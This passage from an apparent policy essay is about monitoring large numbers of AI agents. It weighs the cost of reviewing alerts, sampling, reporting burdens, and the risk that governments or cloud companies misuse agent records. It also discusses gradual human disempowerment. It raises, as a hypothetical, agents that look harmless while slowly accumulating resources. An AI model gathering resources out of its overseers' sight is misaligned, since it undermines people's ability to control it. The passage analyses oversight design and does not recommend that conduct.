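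Their argument makes early monitoring more valuable, and they include measurement among their four kinds of response. They propose indicators such as AI's share of national income, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex new laws are, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

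Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out opposition. The feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make the problem worse, but people have historically organised against technologies that threatened them, and their resistance has changed the outcome. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends present trends. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that AI could help governments predict and suppress protest. Neither side has measured which effect would be stronger, and a public backlash could come too late or be aimed at the wrong target.

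Jedlička also discusses self-fulfilling beliefs, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and bring it down. A monitor's warnings could also be self-fulfilling. If an office announced that half of a country's hospitals depended on one fragile supplier, the hospitals might all try to leave that supplier at once and cause the disruption the office feared. The office might do better to warn the hospitals and the supplier privately, with a fixed date for publication so that they can't ignore the problem indefinitely.

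### Who pays for the warnings, and who gains power from them

People have to review a monitor's alerts, and this can take a large staff. If 200,000 agents each take 100 actions a day and a monitor flags one action in a thousand, it will produce 20,000 alerts a day. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them would take about 208 people working eight hours a day. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, that many of their alerts are false, and that they routinely miss critical ones. Some reviews also need specialist knowledge, for example to judge whether a bank's agent had a defensible or a discriminatory reason for rejecting a customer.

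Monitoring trends produces far fewer alarms, but each one takes more work. An office with 100 indicators might have a false alarm every ten months, and then spend weeks with economists and engineers finding out whether agents caused the change. It would need people ready to do this even after a year with little to investigate.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend watching high-stakes agents closely and others lightly. They report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one safety filter from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what looked suspicious. This approach is sensible for dangerous individual actions, but when the concern is cumulative effects, it could direct attention away from the harmless-looking agents that slowly accumulate resources.

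Another option is sampling, which network engineers use when they log one data packet in a thousand. Sampling 20,000 of 20 million daily actions would be enough to estimate most totals well. However, a company that makes one reservation a day would have about a 69% chance of not appearing in a year's sample. Keeping every record for one principal in a thousand, chosen at random, would show how holdings build up over time, but it would miss most large holders, which would still have to report separately.

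Small deployers would spend a larger share of their revenue on reporting than large ones. If connecting to a reporting system costs €50,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with €500,000 and 0.01% for one with €500 million. Chan and colleagues suggest that rules could apply only to businesses above a certain size. But if 1,000 exempt companies ran 200 agents each, the rules would not cover 200,000 agents. Data centres and payment companies already hold most of the necessary records, so they could report for these small customers.

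The companies that hold the records would gain power too. A cloud company that compiled figures on agents across a market could see which of its customers' competitors were growing and what they were buying. Chan and colleagues warn that if important services accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would feel strong pressure to switch to those deployers, even ones that logged too much or handled the user's language poorly. A system built to detect concentration could then increase it, because more agents would depend on fewer companies.

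The most dangerous combination for a government to have is detailed records and the power to stop particular agents. A government with both could cut off a newspaper's agents the week before an election and call this a safety measure. Kulveit and colleagues describe a more general problem, that using the state to control economic risks makes people more dependent on the state remaining responsive to them.

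Dividing the work would make abuse harder. One office could measure and publish totals but have no power to give orders, another could impose caps that expire unless a legislature renews them, and a court could hear appeals from anyone whose agents had been stopped. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest letting users request a human review of any action that impedes their agent. But these safeguards take time. If consultation and appeals added six months to the port's reaction time, they would use up the six months that the yearly drill left to spare.
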